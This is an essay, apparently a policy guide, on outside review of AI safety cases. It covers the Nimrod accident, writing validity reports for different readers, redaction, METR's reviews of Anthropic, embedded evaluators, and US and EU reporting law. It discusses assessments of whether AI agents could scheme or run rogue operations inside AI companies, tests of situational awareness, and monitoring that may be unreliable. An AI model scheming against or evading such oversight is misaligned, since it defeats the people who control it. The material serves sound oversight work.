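The other change was a correction. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with building biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging.

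Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

The article doesn't name the category, which is presumably weapons of a known kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from those as "very low but not negligible" and already rated the risk from novel weapons as low. The "very low" rating was already wrong when it was published, because Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms at all.

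This was outside the scope of METR's reviews, which covered sabotage and automated research. In May, METR noted that it had not reviewed the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, but someone who heard only that "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report" would have assumed it had. The commentator Zvi (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

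An outside reviewer might have found the gap by asking Anthropic to list everyone who could use the models and say whether the filters ran for each group. But this would have worked only if Anthropic had listed the contractors and checked the setting instead of assuming it was on.

The validity report should state when the evidence ends, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does by giving a window of February 16 to March 16. It should also list the models and sections it covers, the events that would end the verdict early, and who is watching for those events. In the March review, METR asked Anthropic to add one such event to its own list: another major AI developer starting to use a Claude model at scale. That would substantially weaken Anthropic's argument about sabotage at other developers, even if the model itself had changed little.

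When one of these events happens, the team may only need to recheck the claims that the event affects and everything that depends on them, then reissue the report with a new date. If the original verdict was wrong from the start, the team should label the reissued report a correction, because people may need to revisit decisions they made based on that verdict.

### Independent sign-off on the Nimrod

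On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems had produced the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. He called BAE Systems' safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

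BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. At the 2004 meeting where the customer was to accept the work, it did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ sent someone to the meeting without briefing him properly, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave also found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role.

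The Ministry of Defence could have noticed most of this by asking the adviser which reports it had read, how many hazards were still open, what it had objected to, and what BAE Systems had changed as a result. An adviser that had read nothing would have struggled to name the reports, and a count of the open hazards would have shown that the safety case was unfinished.

Haddon-Cave also found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years. This cause is harder to guard against, and it turned the safety case into paperwork to confirm that belief. But the hazard had been in the aircraft for decades before the fire.

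Reviewers of AI face the same temptation when a model has been in use for a while and nothing terrible has happened. METR relied partly on such a record, though a much shorter one, in both of its 2026 reviews. It handled this well in the May review by stating that the case was inadequate and then explaining what other evidence it was using. When QinetiQ gave its approval, it did not give the Ministry of Defence any such warning.

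### How to tell whether a review was done well

The questions about the Nimrod are a good start for any review. A reader should also look for:

- a list of what the reviewers asked for and did not get;
- answers from the developer that the reviewers checked against a second source;
- doubts that they dropped, with reasons;
- parts of the case that they did not review;
- at least one point on which they changed their own minds.

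METR's reviews do well on most of these. They are weakest on checking the developer's answers, because a single interview is not much of a check on a long list of assurances.

A commissioner who wants a more direct test can plant faults in a copy of the case, with the developer's agreement. Suppose it plants ten, and the team finds seven of them along with 14 real faults. If real faults are about as easy to find as planted ones, the case has about $14 / 0.7 = 20$ real faults, of which the team missed about 6. Planted faults are often easier to find, so the true number missed is probably higher. The commissioner should tell the team which faults were planted before it sends anything to the developer or decides on a verdict.

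None of this shows that reviews prevent harm. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that there is little evidence that safety cases reduce harm, and there is even less evidence about reviewing them. METR's exchanges with Anthropic corrected a false statement about a survey and uncovered a possible problem in training. They improved the documents and what people know about the models, but nobody has measured whether they made an accident less likely. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have saved the Nimrod is a well-informed judgement about one aircraft, made with hindsight.

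Better evidence would be hard to get because severe accidents are rare. Suppose that each system of a certain kind has one severe accident every 100 years on average, and that a reviewed safety case halves the rate. If researchers followed 20 systems with reviewed cases and 20 without for ten years, they would expect one accident in the first group and two in the second. The first group would have about a 39% chance of having at least as many accidents as the second, even though the reviews worked. Researchers would learn more quickly by counting the serious faults found after deployment in parts of safety cases that outsiders had reviewed and in parts they hadn't.

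## What different readers need from the report

The validity report states the verdict and the reasons for it, but review teams have little guidance on what else to include. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks for a clear account of the analysis and a final recommendation, and otherwise says only that the contents and recipients depend on who ordered the review. That may determine who receives the report, but the party that ordered the review may not be the one that acts on the report, as with the manufacturer and the pharmacy chain in the pill bottle example.

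ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts, distinguishes the party that hires the practitioner, the party responsible for whatever the practitioner examines, and the intended users, whom the practitioner expects to use the report. The responsible party can be one of the intended users but not the only one. In a review of DeepMind's safety case, DeepMind would be the responsible party and might also have hired the reviewers. Its board could still be an intended user, because the responsible party and the intended users can belong to the same organisation. But if only the people who wrote the case were going to read the report, the reviewers would be working as consultants.

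The team should name the intended readers on the first page. If the commissioner asked a narrower question than the reader's decision requires, the team should say that too.

### Five readers

| Reader | Decision or belief | Questions to answer | Detail and evidence | Form of the verdict | Likely misreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's safety team | What to fix in the case, the tests or the system | Which step fails, why, and what would answer the doubt? | Every defeater, with its place in the argument and the replies so far | The verdict, then the status of each defeater | "If we fix everything on the list, the case will pass" |
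| Executive or board | Whether to deploy, delay or restrict | Does the case support this deployment? What could overturn it? | About two pages, with the few doubts that could change the decision | One sentence that names the decision, then any conditions | "The reviewers approved the deployment" |
| Regulator | Whether the developer has met its legal duties | What did the team check, against what standard, and with what access? | The full report, the record of defeaters and a list of missing documents | The verdict against a stated standard, for a stated version and date | "Someone has checked this, so we don't need to" |
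| Outside researchers | Whether the reasoning is right and applies elsewhere | Can others check each step? Is the fault specific to this case? | Diagrams, test descriptions, sources and the reasons for each rating | The verdict, with separate reasons for each finding | "This refutes every argument of this type" |
| Public | How far to trust the company's claim | Who checked it, who paid, and what did they conclude? | A paragraph or a page in ordinary words | One or two plain sentences | "The model is safe" or "the model is dangerous" |

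The developer's safety team needs a list of every concern, however small. CAA doesn't let assessors discard a concern because they are short of time or consider it a low priority. Assessors classify each outstanding concern as a deficiency if it would make the safety case unacceptable, and otherwise as a comment. Someone also looks for concerns that together point to a bigger one. In DeepMind's safety case, the missing definition of severe harm, the unclear setting and the lack of detail about oversight might suggest that the case wasn't written for a particular deployment.

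Deciding how specific the advice should be is harder. If the report describes three new tests exactly, the developer may add those three and still miss much of what matters. For the situational awareness tests, Barrett and colleagues suggest covering awareness that comes from prompts, stored memory and several sessions. This is about the right level of detail, because DeepMind learns what is missing and can design the tests itself. When a developer fills a gap by answering a question, CAA wants the answer added to the safety case. Otherwise the next reader will find the same gap.

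A board needs a much shorter document. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the British Ministry of Defence's guidance on buying equipment, says the person who approves a safety case report needs a concise summary of how strong and complete the argument is. A regulator needs much more technical detail, with references to the underlying documents. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) says weaknesses should be easy to find, for instance in the summary or main conclusions. It also warns against undue pessimism, which can mislead decision-makers too.

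Boards may want the reviewers to tell them whether to deploy the model. It would be odd for the reviewers to answer, since they have not studied the model's benefits or the downsides of a delay.

ASEMS divides responsibility in the same way. A safety case may legitimately conclude that a system is not safe enough, and the report must make this clear. The Duty Holder, who is responsible for the system in use, then decides whether to use it anyway. Reviewers of an AI safety case can still tell the board which options the verdict leaves open, such as deploying the model without stored memory.

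ASEMS asks how the people who need to know about conditions like that will hear of them, how anyone will enforce them, and whether several might interact badly. If the board approves the model only without stored memory, someone has to tell the engineers and make sure nobody turns the memory on. ASEMS also requires a written argument, with evidence, from anyone who decides not to follow independent advice. If advisers keep raising the same safety issue and the project team keeps dismissing it, someone more senior has to endorse the dismissal. A review team can make this easier by numbering its recommendations and asking the board to reply to each.

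The report should also explain what a signature means. In ASEMS, "agreeing" a document means confirming that it fairly represents the situation as far as the signatory knows. "Endorsing" it means confirming that it meets policy and good practice, and "authorising" it means accepting responsibility. Other defence documents use some of these words differently. Without definitions, a board member might sign to show that she has read the report, while the safety team thinks she has accepted the risk.

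A regulator may need to answer a different question from the reviewers. In British nuclear regulation, an operator has to show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Reviewers who assess only whether a model could cause severe harm don't answer this question, because the risk might be low even if the developer left out a reasonably practicable safeguard. They should either relate their findings to the legal test or say that they didn't assess it. The regulator also needs to know what material the reviewers couldn't see, so that it can use its own powers to request that material.

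Researchers need enough detail to disagree with the reviewers. They also benefit if the report separates general objections, such as the one to testing a model only from the outside, from specific ones, such as the complaint that DeepMind's awareness tests are too similar to each other. A researcher might find the general objection more interesting, but DeepMind can fix the tests much sooner than it can address the general one.

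Most of the public will see only a paragraph or a headline. The team should write that paragraph itself and ask the commissioner to use it unchanged. If the verdict is unfavourable, the paragraph should state it first and then explain that a weak argument for safety doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. If the explanation comes first, it may sound like reassurance.

These five groups leave out the people who use and supervise the system. ONR says a safety case is important to operators and maintenance staff, among others, and the ASEMS report template has a section for operators on limits of use and the main risks. For DeepMind's case, these readers would be the engineers who give the model tasks and check its work. If the case assumes that a person reads every change before it goes live, that person ought to know about the assumption. A page of instructions would probably be enough.

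### How much work lies behind the verdict

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less and reports whether anything came up that suggests a serious error. For the pill bottle, the two verdicts might be:

- Reasonable assurance: "In the reviewers' opinion, the safety case supports its claim that children under five cannot get the pills."
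- Limited assurance: "The reviewers found nothing to suggest that the safety case fails to support its claim."

The limited verdict would be true even if the reviewers had spent only ten minutes on the case. ISAE 3000 therefore requires a limited assurance report to include a summary of the work done and a statement that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

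A small calculation shows why this matters. Let $p$ be the chance, before the review, that the case has a serious fault, and $d$ the chance that the team would find such a fault. If the team never reports a fault that isn't there, the chance that a fault remains after it finds nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose that $p$, the chance of a serious fault before the review, is 50%, and that two teams each truthfully report "we found no serious fault". If a thorough team would find such a fault 90% of the time, the chance that one remains is about 9%. If a hurried team would find it only 30% of the time, the chance is about 41%.

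An unfavourable verdict can need much less work than a favourable one, because one decisive fault is enough. Barrett and colleagues could show from public documents that DeepMind's published case had important gaps. The same documents would not have been enough for a favourable verdict on deployment, because they didn't describe how the model would be overseen.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company. At the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way. Brundage and colleagues think the first level matches the best current practice, and want the leading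 companies to reach the second soon. They don't think the third and fourth are feasible yet. Their definition of an audit requires deep access to non-public information, so the review of DeepMind's case would not count as one.

Readers could easily mistake these levels for grades. If one company got a bad report at level 2 and another got a good one at level 1, someone who saw only the numbers would prefer the wrong company. Each version of a validity report should therefore state, next to the verdict, how much work went into the review, whether or not it also gives a numbered level.

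Under ISAE 3000, the intended users should also have access to the criteria the practitioner applied. For DeepMind's case, these include the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. A board that would consider a loss of $500 million severe can't interpret the verdict properly unless it knows that the reviewers set the threshold at $1 billion.

### Restricted and general reports

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has two kinds of report on how well companies protect the data they handle for their customers. A SOC 2 report describes the company's system, the auditor's tests and the results. Only the company, its customers and others who know enough to understand the report may use it. A SOC 3 report applies the same kind of criteria but leaves out the detailed tests and results, and anyone may read it.

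The restriction helps keep details secret, but it also keeps the report from readers who might misinterpret it. Suppose an auditor checks the accounts of 40 former employees and finds that the company closed one account two days late. A customer's security engineer can judge whether that is serious, but someone without security knowledge might think the company had been hacked.

Without the tests, however, readers of the SOC 3 report can't see exceptions like the late account. An auditor can still give a favourable opinion if there are only a few exceptions and they aren't serious enough to change it. Readers of the SOC 2 report can see the exceptions and disagree with that opinion.

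This matters more for AI safety cases, because experts agree much less about what makes one good enough than about when to close an account. The public version should therefore include, along with the opinion, at least the number of defeaters still open, a description of the most serious ones in plain words, and a list of the main parts of the case that nobody checked.

### What British assessors write

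In aviation, the assessors' report is an internal document for the regulator. CAA wants it to record which phases of the assessment took place and what the assessors found. The regulator keeps it on file for later decisions and has separate procedures for telling the service provider about the findings.

The CAA distinguishes a potential safety issue with the proposed change from a deficiency in the safety case, a distinction that would also be useful in AI. Most of the findings about DeepMind's case would count as deficiencies in the case. A board that saw them labelled this way would be less likely to think the reviewers had found something dangerous in the model.

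Under ASEMS, if a defence project has an Independent Safety Auditor, the auditor prepares a formal report that goes into the Safety Case Report. The person who authorises the document therefore receives both the developer's argument and the auditor's opinion. The project should resolve the auditor's observations satisfactorily before that person signs. DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card could similarly link to the outside review, so that readers who follow the card's citation to the argument can find the objections too.

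In nuclear power, ONR's inspectors write assessment reports in their specialist fields, and a project assessment report draws on these to recommend whether ONR should give permission. ONR's guidance on safety cases covers the operator's documents, but its advice on structure also works for a review. It describes a hierarchy in which the top document makes sense by itself and points to more detailed documents below. Each level should use language that its readers understand.

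A review team can write one report for all five groups of readers. The first page can be the public statement, followed by a two-page summary for the board. The main body can serve regulators and researchers, and the record of defeaters can go at the end for the developer's safety team. A board member who doubts a sentence in the summary can then look up the reasons for it. The team needs separate versions only when some readers aren't allowed to see the later sections.

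### One finding for four readers

Barrett and colleagues found that nine of DeepMind's eleven situational awareness evaluations test much the same thing. The examples below show how a team might report this, but none of the wording comes from the actual review.

- Illustration for the developer's safety team: "Nine of the eleven tasks test whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file, so the set contains about three distinct tests (see D1.2.2.1-2). The results are weak evidence that the model would lack situational awareness in deployment. Add tasks in which it could learn about its setting from prompts, stored memory or several sessions, and test its tool use separately."
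- Illustration for the board: "The company ran eleven tests of whether the model understands the setting it is running in, but nine are so alike that the set contains about three distinct tests. The results are weak evidence that the model would lack this understanding in deployment. The case could rely on the tests of stealth instead, but those are weak evidence about deployment too."
- Illustration for a regulator: "Nine of the eleven tasks test whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file, so the set contains about three distinct tests. The results are weak evidence that the model would lack situational awareness in deployment. The reviewers worked from published material, in which the developer does not argue that the tasks cover every part of its own definition of situational awareness."
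- Illustration for the public: "The company ran eleven tests of whether its AI model understands the setting it is running in, but nine were so alike that there were really about three. The results are weak evidence that the model would lack this understanding when the company's staff use it. This does not show that the model has the understanding, or that it is dangerous."

The safety team gets a label and advice on what to do. The board learns how the finding affects the rest of the case, because DeepMind needs only one of the two abilities to be absent. The regulator learns what material the reviewers used, and the public gets a warning against the most likely misunderstanding. But every version has the same numbers, calls the evidence weak, and refers to the deployed model.

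Small changes in wording can change the finding. "The tests could be broader" makes fixing the problem sound optional. "Most of the tests were worthless" overstates the problem, because nine similar failures still show something about how the model handles configuration files. "The model may understand its setting" treats a lack of evidence against an ability as evidence for it.

Putting technical terms into plain language is also risky. Describing situational awareness as "understands the setting it is running in" leaves out part of DeepMind's definition, which includes using facts about the setting and looking for more, but this is acceptable in a short summary. "Is aware of itself" would be much worse, because many readers would think the tests were about consciousness.

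All four illustrations leave out a point in DeepMind's favour. The reviewers thought the results were moderate evidence that the model doesn't reliably do the specific things the tasks measured. DeepMind could reasonably ask the team to include this. If the team agrees, it should add the point to all four versions.

### Can the verdict depend on the reader?

Every reader should get the same findings and verdict, but the explanation, the amount of detail and the recommendations can vary. Similarly, ISAE 3000 allows a short report with only the required elements, or a long one that adds findings, recommendations and other explanations that aren't meant to affect the conclusion.

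The main reason to give every reader the same verdict is that readers rely on each other. If the board reads that the case has "some gaps" while the regulator reads that it "does not support deployment", the regulator will assume the board approved the model despite a clear warning. Using one verdict also protects the reviewers from pressure to write a gentler one for whoever is paying.

Whether a safety case is good enough depends on the decision it informs. It might be good enough for researchers to build on and still be a poor basis for deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewers are 80% confident in the central claim. A researcher choosing a project might need only 60%, while a board deciding whether to deploy might need 99%. CAA's assessors likewise consider the purpose of the review when they decide whether a concern is a deficiency or a comment.

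This objection is correct, so the verdict has to name the decision it applies to, but every reader should still get the same verdict. For DeepMind's case, the team could write: "The safety case does not justify deploying the model inside the company. It is a useful research example of how to set out such an argument." Barrett and colleagues in effect hold both views, since they also call the case an excellent example for their experiment. Researchers and board members should all receive both sentences. A researcher who saw only the second might cite the case as one that outside experts had approved.

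The team should give verdicts only for decisions it has assessed. Brundage and colleagues point out that investors and insurers also need reliable information about AI safeguards. An insurer might want to use a review to price a policy, but a team that considered only deployment hasn't estimated how often insurance claims would arise. Similarly, if the criteria were designed for a special purpose, ISAE 3000 requires the report to warn readers that the results may not suit another purpose.

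Two versions of the report can leave very different impressions even if their findings are identical. One could begin with how carefully DeepMind ran its tests and mention the doubts about oversight at the end, while the other does the reverse. So every version should begin with the verdict, followed by the most serious open defeater. The recommendations also have to be consistent across versions. The reviewers can't tell the safety team that tests over several sessions are essential before deployment and tell the board that they would only be a useful addition.

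### Checking that the versions agree

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Using the same order in every version makes differences easier to spot. The team can then check them as follows:

1. Finish the full report first. The leader makes a master list of everything that has to match, including the verdict and the decision it concerns, the model version and setting, the dates, the amount of work, the most serious open defeaters, any dissent, and the parts that nobody checked. The list should also include each number and each word that describes the strength of the evidence.
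2. Trace every factual sentence in a shorter version back to the full report. If a sentence has no source there, the team should either delete it or add the finding to the full report with its evidence.
3. Compare each version directly with the master list.
4. Give each version to someone who hasn't seen the others. Ask what the reviewers concluded, about which system and decision, how sure they were, what their most serious doubt was, and what they didn't check.
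5. Put the same date and version number on all of them. If a correction changes an item on the master list, reissue every version.

Comparing each version with the master list keeps the wording from gradually softening. Suppose the full report has "weak evidence", the board summary has "limited evidence", and someone then writes the public statement from the board summary and changes the phrase to "some evidence". Each change looks harmless, but a reader could take "some evidence" as mild support for the company's claim.

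The test with fresh readers can catch problems that the other steps miss, because a sentence may match the master list and still mislead. If one person reads the public statement and concludes that the model is dangerous, while another reads the board summary and concludes that the company needs better tests, at least one version needs rewriting. The team should use readers who resemble the real ones where it can. An AI researcher will probably understand "weak evidence about deployment" as the reviewers intended, but a newspaper reader may not.

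## Redaction, publication rights and legal duties to report

A developer may stop some readers from seeing a report that the review team wrote for them. Developers have real secrets, and a report that explains how to get past a safeguard could help an attacker. But whoever controls the redactions also controls how much of the verdict readers can check. The team and the developer should agree in the terms of reference, before the review starts, who decides what is redacted and who can see the report, because after an unfavourable verdict every redaction will look suspicious.

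| What the reader gets | What the reader can check | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full private report | Every step, and the evidence behind it | A leak, or a circle of readers too small to notice mistakes |
| Redacted public report | The reasoning, except where it depends on missing evidence | The cuts may remove the evidence that matters most |
| Public summary | Whether the conclusions fit together | Nobody can see how the reviewers reached them |
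| Verdict alone | Nothing | The reader has to trust the reviewers completely |

Different readers can get different versions of the report. The pharmacy chain might get the full report on the pill bottle, and its customers a redacted one. But if the chain gets only the verdict, it can't notice that the reviewers forgot about worn caps.

### What the developer can change

A developer may have the power to stop publication, remove information, or change what the reviewers say. Readers need to know which of these powers it had and how it used them, as two assessments that METR published in autumn 2026 show.

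*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came about two weeks later and covered how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It let METR share its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A reader of the terms alone would probably have expected the review with the veto to lose more.

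METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is good practice, though METR notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

The cuts affected some claims more than others. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that, in the public version, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also estimates that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez). Readers can therefore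 examine at least some of the evidence for the first estimate but mostly have to take the second on trust.

That is a serious loss, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside researcher might have read it differently.

The cuts also affect whether the public can hold Anthropic to its own commitments. Rodriguez says Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer internal monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already reached that point. METR used a private version of the report and much other non-public data, so outsiders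 can't fully judge who is right.

METR's full report was about 100 pages long and drew on roughly 15 staff interviews, but thezvi quotes METR as saying that in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information from the reviewers because it was too sensitive. A validity report should list such items separately from evidence that the reviewers saw but the public didn't. Readers can consider how far they trust the reviewers' judgment of the evidence hidden only from the public, but no outsider has checked the items that the reviewers didn't see either.

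People can misunderstand even a clear statement about redaction. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung*, a German radio item, told listeners that Anthropic had reworked the content of METR's report. METR stated that Anthropic removed information, which is different from rewriting the findings. A sentence such as "The company removed evidence but did not change our conclusions" would make this mistake less likely, provided it is true.

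### How cuts can mislead without changing a word

A developer that can't touch the verdict can still make its position look stronger by choosing which evidence to remove. Imagine that reviewers find eight independent pieces of evidence, four for the developer's claim and four against it. Each favourable piece doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each unfavourable piece halves them. Together they leave the odds where they started. If the developer removes three of the unfavourable pieces, the remaining evidence multiplies the odds by

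$$\frac{2^4}{2} = 8.$$

A reader who started out 50% sure of the claim and took the public evidence at face value would end up about 89% sure, even though every published sentence is true.

There is no sign that Anthropic chose its cuts this way. It told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and the published conclusion is hardly flattering. thezvi reads the report as implying that the hidden evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the public evidence does. If so, the cuts made the case for an alarming conclusion look weaker to the public than it was.

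Anthropic's reason for the redaction is also hard for outsiders to assess. A method that speeds up AI research is a trade secret, and publishing it might lead rivals to develop dangerous models sooner. Commercial and safety concerns both favour redacting it, so readers can't tell from the redaction alone which mattered more.

### A procedure for redactions

Reviewers and developers can avoid many of these problems by agreeing on a procedure in the terms of reference:

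1. The team finishes the full report, including the verdict, before the developer proposes any cuts.
2. The developer marks each proposed cut and gives a reason, such as security, trade secrets or privacy. It has to do this by a fixed date, so that it can't delay publication by taking months to decide.
3. The team accepts the cut, suggests a vaguer wording or objects. If the two can't agree, a named third party decides. A regulator would be a good choice if it is allowed to see the material.
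4. The public version shows where each cut is and which claim depends on the missing evidence.
5. The team states whether the public evidence alone would justify the verdict.

The fourth step applies the rule in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that developers should acknowledge withheld evidence and explain its role. For the pill bottle, the note might read: "The manufacturer removed the design of the locking ring to protect a trade secret. The claim that worn caps stay locked depends on that design." Customers can then see which claim they can't check without learning anything that would help a competitor.

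The fifth step is the most useful for a reader in a hurry. A team might write, "We think the case supports its conclusion, but a reader could not establish that from this version." The developer shouldn't be able to remove this sentence, because readers then couldn't tell whether a report without it was complete.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR used a different arrangement for its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read those models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their AI agents. The report covers whether such agents would have the means, motive and opportunity to intentionally cause harm inside an AI company.

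METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, also describes a separate private report for each company.

Each company could therefore get a detailed account of its own weaknesses, while the public got METR's conclusions about all four. But a company's power to approve which evidence is published is still considerable. It couldn't make METR call a monitoring system reliable, for example, but it could stop METR from publishing the test that showed the system was unreliable. In that case, the reviewers should be free to say that their conclusion depends on evidence they can't show.

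*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from secureainow, reports METR's public conclusion that current agents lacked the judgement and reliability to keep a rogue operation going under serious investigation. METR also warned that the agents' means, motive and opportunity could all grow significantly within months.

METR tied this assessment to a particular period at the companies rather than to a model's release. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of this kind much more promising for assessing misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. They also change what the public can learn, because if a company has to publish a report only when it releases a model, outsiders may hear nothing about a more capable model that its staff have been using for months.

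### Embedded evaluators

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access much like its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the information and share their evidence and reasoning. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A later Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cites a source who said Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations.

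Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

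Readers who hear that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic's models therefore need to know which level the evaluators were on. A favourable report from the first level is weaker evidence than the same report from the third, partly because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable first-level report. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. That prospect might make an evaluator reluctant to write a harsh first review.

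News reports differ slightly on the limits on METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. NDTV reports that METR won't have access to these categories. The difference matters because METR can warn readers about evidence it has seen but can't publish, but it may not know what it is missing if it never sees the evidence.

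Anthropic's cuts to the November assessment went well beyond those categories, possibly because METR had begun that work in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's next assessment should show whether the new limits are as narrow in practice as they sound.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank inspector has legal powers and reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and METR can put pressure on the company mainly by publishing. Control over publication therefore matters more for METR than for a bank inspector, whose findings are usually confidential.

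### What companies have promised

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risks. The company promised that, in certain circumstances, outside reviewers would review its risk reports in unredacted or minimally redacted form. It has since changed the rules on redaction and review, as its August report records.

According to Zvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, but METR reviewed two of its sections and SecureBio reviewed a third. These reviews came from separate agreements with the company, so they don't show that anyone could have forced Anthropic to get them.

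In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that pledge by hiring an auditor only to check that it follows its own policy, without asking anyone to examine its safety argument. OpenAI has also promised to embed outside evaluators, according to UA.News, and its November agreements with four organisations are a step towards doing so.

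### What the law requires

secureainow points out that no American federal framework requires AI companies to submit to independent assessment of the risks from their internal use of AI. The main written duties come from Europe and from individual states. The table compares three sets of rules. A Model Report is the document in which a developer explains a model's risks to the EU's AI Office.

| Rules | What officials receive | What the public receives | Outside assessment |
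| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only if national security law requires them | A summary, where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Qualified outsiders test the model, with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The developer has to disclose how far outsiders were involved, but doesn't have to involve any |
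| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |

The European code comes closest to requiring a safety case. In the Model Report, a developer must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can then read the argument and question it, but the code doesn't require an outside team to review it. Signing the code is voluntary, though developers who don't sign must still obey the AI Act.

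Under the code, outside evaluators test the model unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or the developer has properly tried and failed to find qualified evaluators. The developer includes any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. A review team could ask for the same control in its contract.

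SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule covers only the developer's own documents, but it is sensible, and a commissioner could easily adopt it for outside reviewers' reports.

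The summaries and incident reports that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may therefore know about a risk that outside researchers can't look up.

Two other California bills from 2025 concerned who would carry out assessments. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill would by itself have required a developer to show its safety case to a reviewer. Bills often change a lot before a final vote, so anyone relying on either should check its current text and status.

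### An audit or a review of the argument?

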